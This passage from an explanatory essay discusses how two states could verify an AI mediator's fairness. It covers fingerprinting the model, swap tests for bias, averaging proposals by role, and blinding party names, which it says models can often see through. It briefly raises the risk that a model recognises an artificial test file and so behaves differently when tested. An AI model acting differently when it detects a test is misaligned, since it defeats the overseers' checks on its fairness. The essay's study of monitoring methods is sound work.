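Before opening the files, the states take a fingerprint of the mediator, covering the model, its instructions and its settings. They check it again when the talks begin and after every session. This prevents the developer from replacing or updating the mediator after the test, but it does not reveal what the developer built in beforehand. The states also need a copy of the model on a computer that neither controls alone, and a company with a closed model may refuse to provide one because somebody could steal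 it. Without a copy, they can only repeat some of the test questions and compare the answers, which could easily miss a small change. Freezing the model also rules out later repairs.

Once the talks begin, the states run the swap test on their own dispute. Whenever the mediator is about to propose terms, they give a second copy the same record with the parties swapped. This can reveal a bias that appears in this dispute but in none of the 300 others. It doubles the computing cost, which is small, but somebody also has to swap the parties throughout a long file and decide which facts should move with them. If the swapped file looks artificial, the second copy may recognise that it is being tested.

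The states also need to agree on what to do if the two copies disagree. One option is to average the proposals by role. If the holder gets 60 units when it is X and 52 when it is Y, the states receive a proposal of 56 for the holder. In the earlier notation, where *M* is the mediator and *s* exchanges the parties, the averaged mediator is

*M*′(*x*) = ½[*M*(*x*) + *s*(*M*(*s*(*x*)))]

Exchanging the parties twice restores the original dispute, so

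*M*′(*s*(*x*)) = ½[*M*(*s*(*x*)) + *s*(*M*(*x*))] = *s*(*M*′(*x*))

This is the swap condition, so the averaged mediator meets it even if the original one does not. But averaging works for quantities, not for summaries or questions. It also removes justified differences. In the chemical plant dispute, the mediator proposed 12 visits for the state with a record of hiding plants and 4 for the other. Averaging would give both states 8.

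Finally, each state can read every answer from the test and rerun any dispute. This prevents the computer's operator from reporting only the convenient results, but the secret disputes can't be used as secret tests again. The states can't inspect the live runs as freely, because these may include what each party told the mediator in private. A clerk whom both states trust could read the confidential material and report only the size of the gap, but this requires trusting a person, which the rest of the procedure tries to avoid.

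### Hiding the names instead

Blinding, or removing the parties' identities before the mediator sees the dispute, looks much simpler than swap testing. If it worked perfectly, both versions of a swapped pair would be the same text, so the parties' identities could not affect the mediator's response. The states would not need secret disputes or thresholds, but a clerk or a separate copy of the model would still have to remove the names.

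But a model can often work out who the parties are. Karvonen and Marks tested this by adding membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard or Morehouse, or mostly white, such as Georgetown or Emory. Several models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. The colleges may also differ in prestige and other ways, but the internal correction for race reduced the gap, which suggests the models were responding partly to race. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also examines hiring bias from subtle social and cultural markers in anonymised résumés.

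States are much easier to recognise than job applicants because there are so few of them. The United Nations has 193 members, so eight yes-or-no facts could identify any one of them if each fact halved the list (2⁸ is 256). In some disputes, one fact is enough to identify the parties. A model that reads about an island with its own government since 1949, claimed by a much larger neighbour, will recognise Taiwan and China even if their names are replaced with "State A" and "State B".

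The states could remove more facts, but a mediator can't divide a fishing quota sensibly without knowing about coastlines, past catches and treaties. Rounding the figures or moving the dispute to an invented sea would make the states harder to recognize, but it would also make the advice less useful. Hiding the names also removes relevant facts that the model would have known from them, such as a state's treaty status, unless the states add those facts back.

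The parties can check the blinding by asking a fresh copy of the model to name the two states. If it names them correctly in 90 of 100 runs, the blinding has failed. If it can't name them, the parties have some reassurance but no proof, because a fact can affect a model's answer without appearing in what it writes.

Failed blinding also makes bias harder to measure. If the model can identify China from the facts, it can still do so after the tester swaps the labels "State A" and "State B", so its proposal may stay the same however much it favours China. To measure that bias, the tester has to restore the names and run an ordinary swap. Blinding is therefore more useful for narrow questions, such as how to word a clause on reporting accidents at sea, where the mediator needs almost no information about either state.
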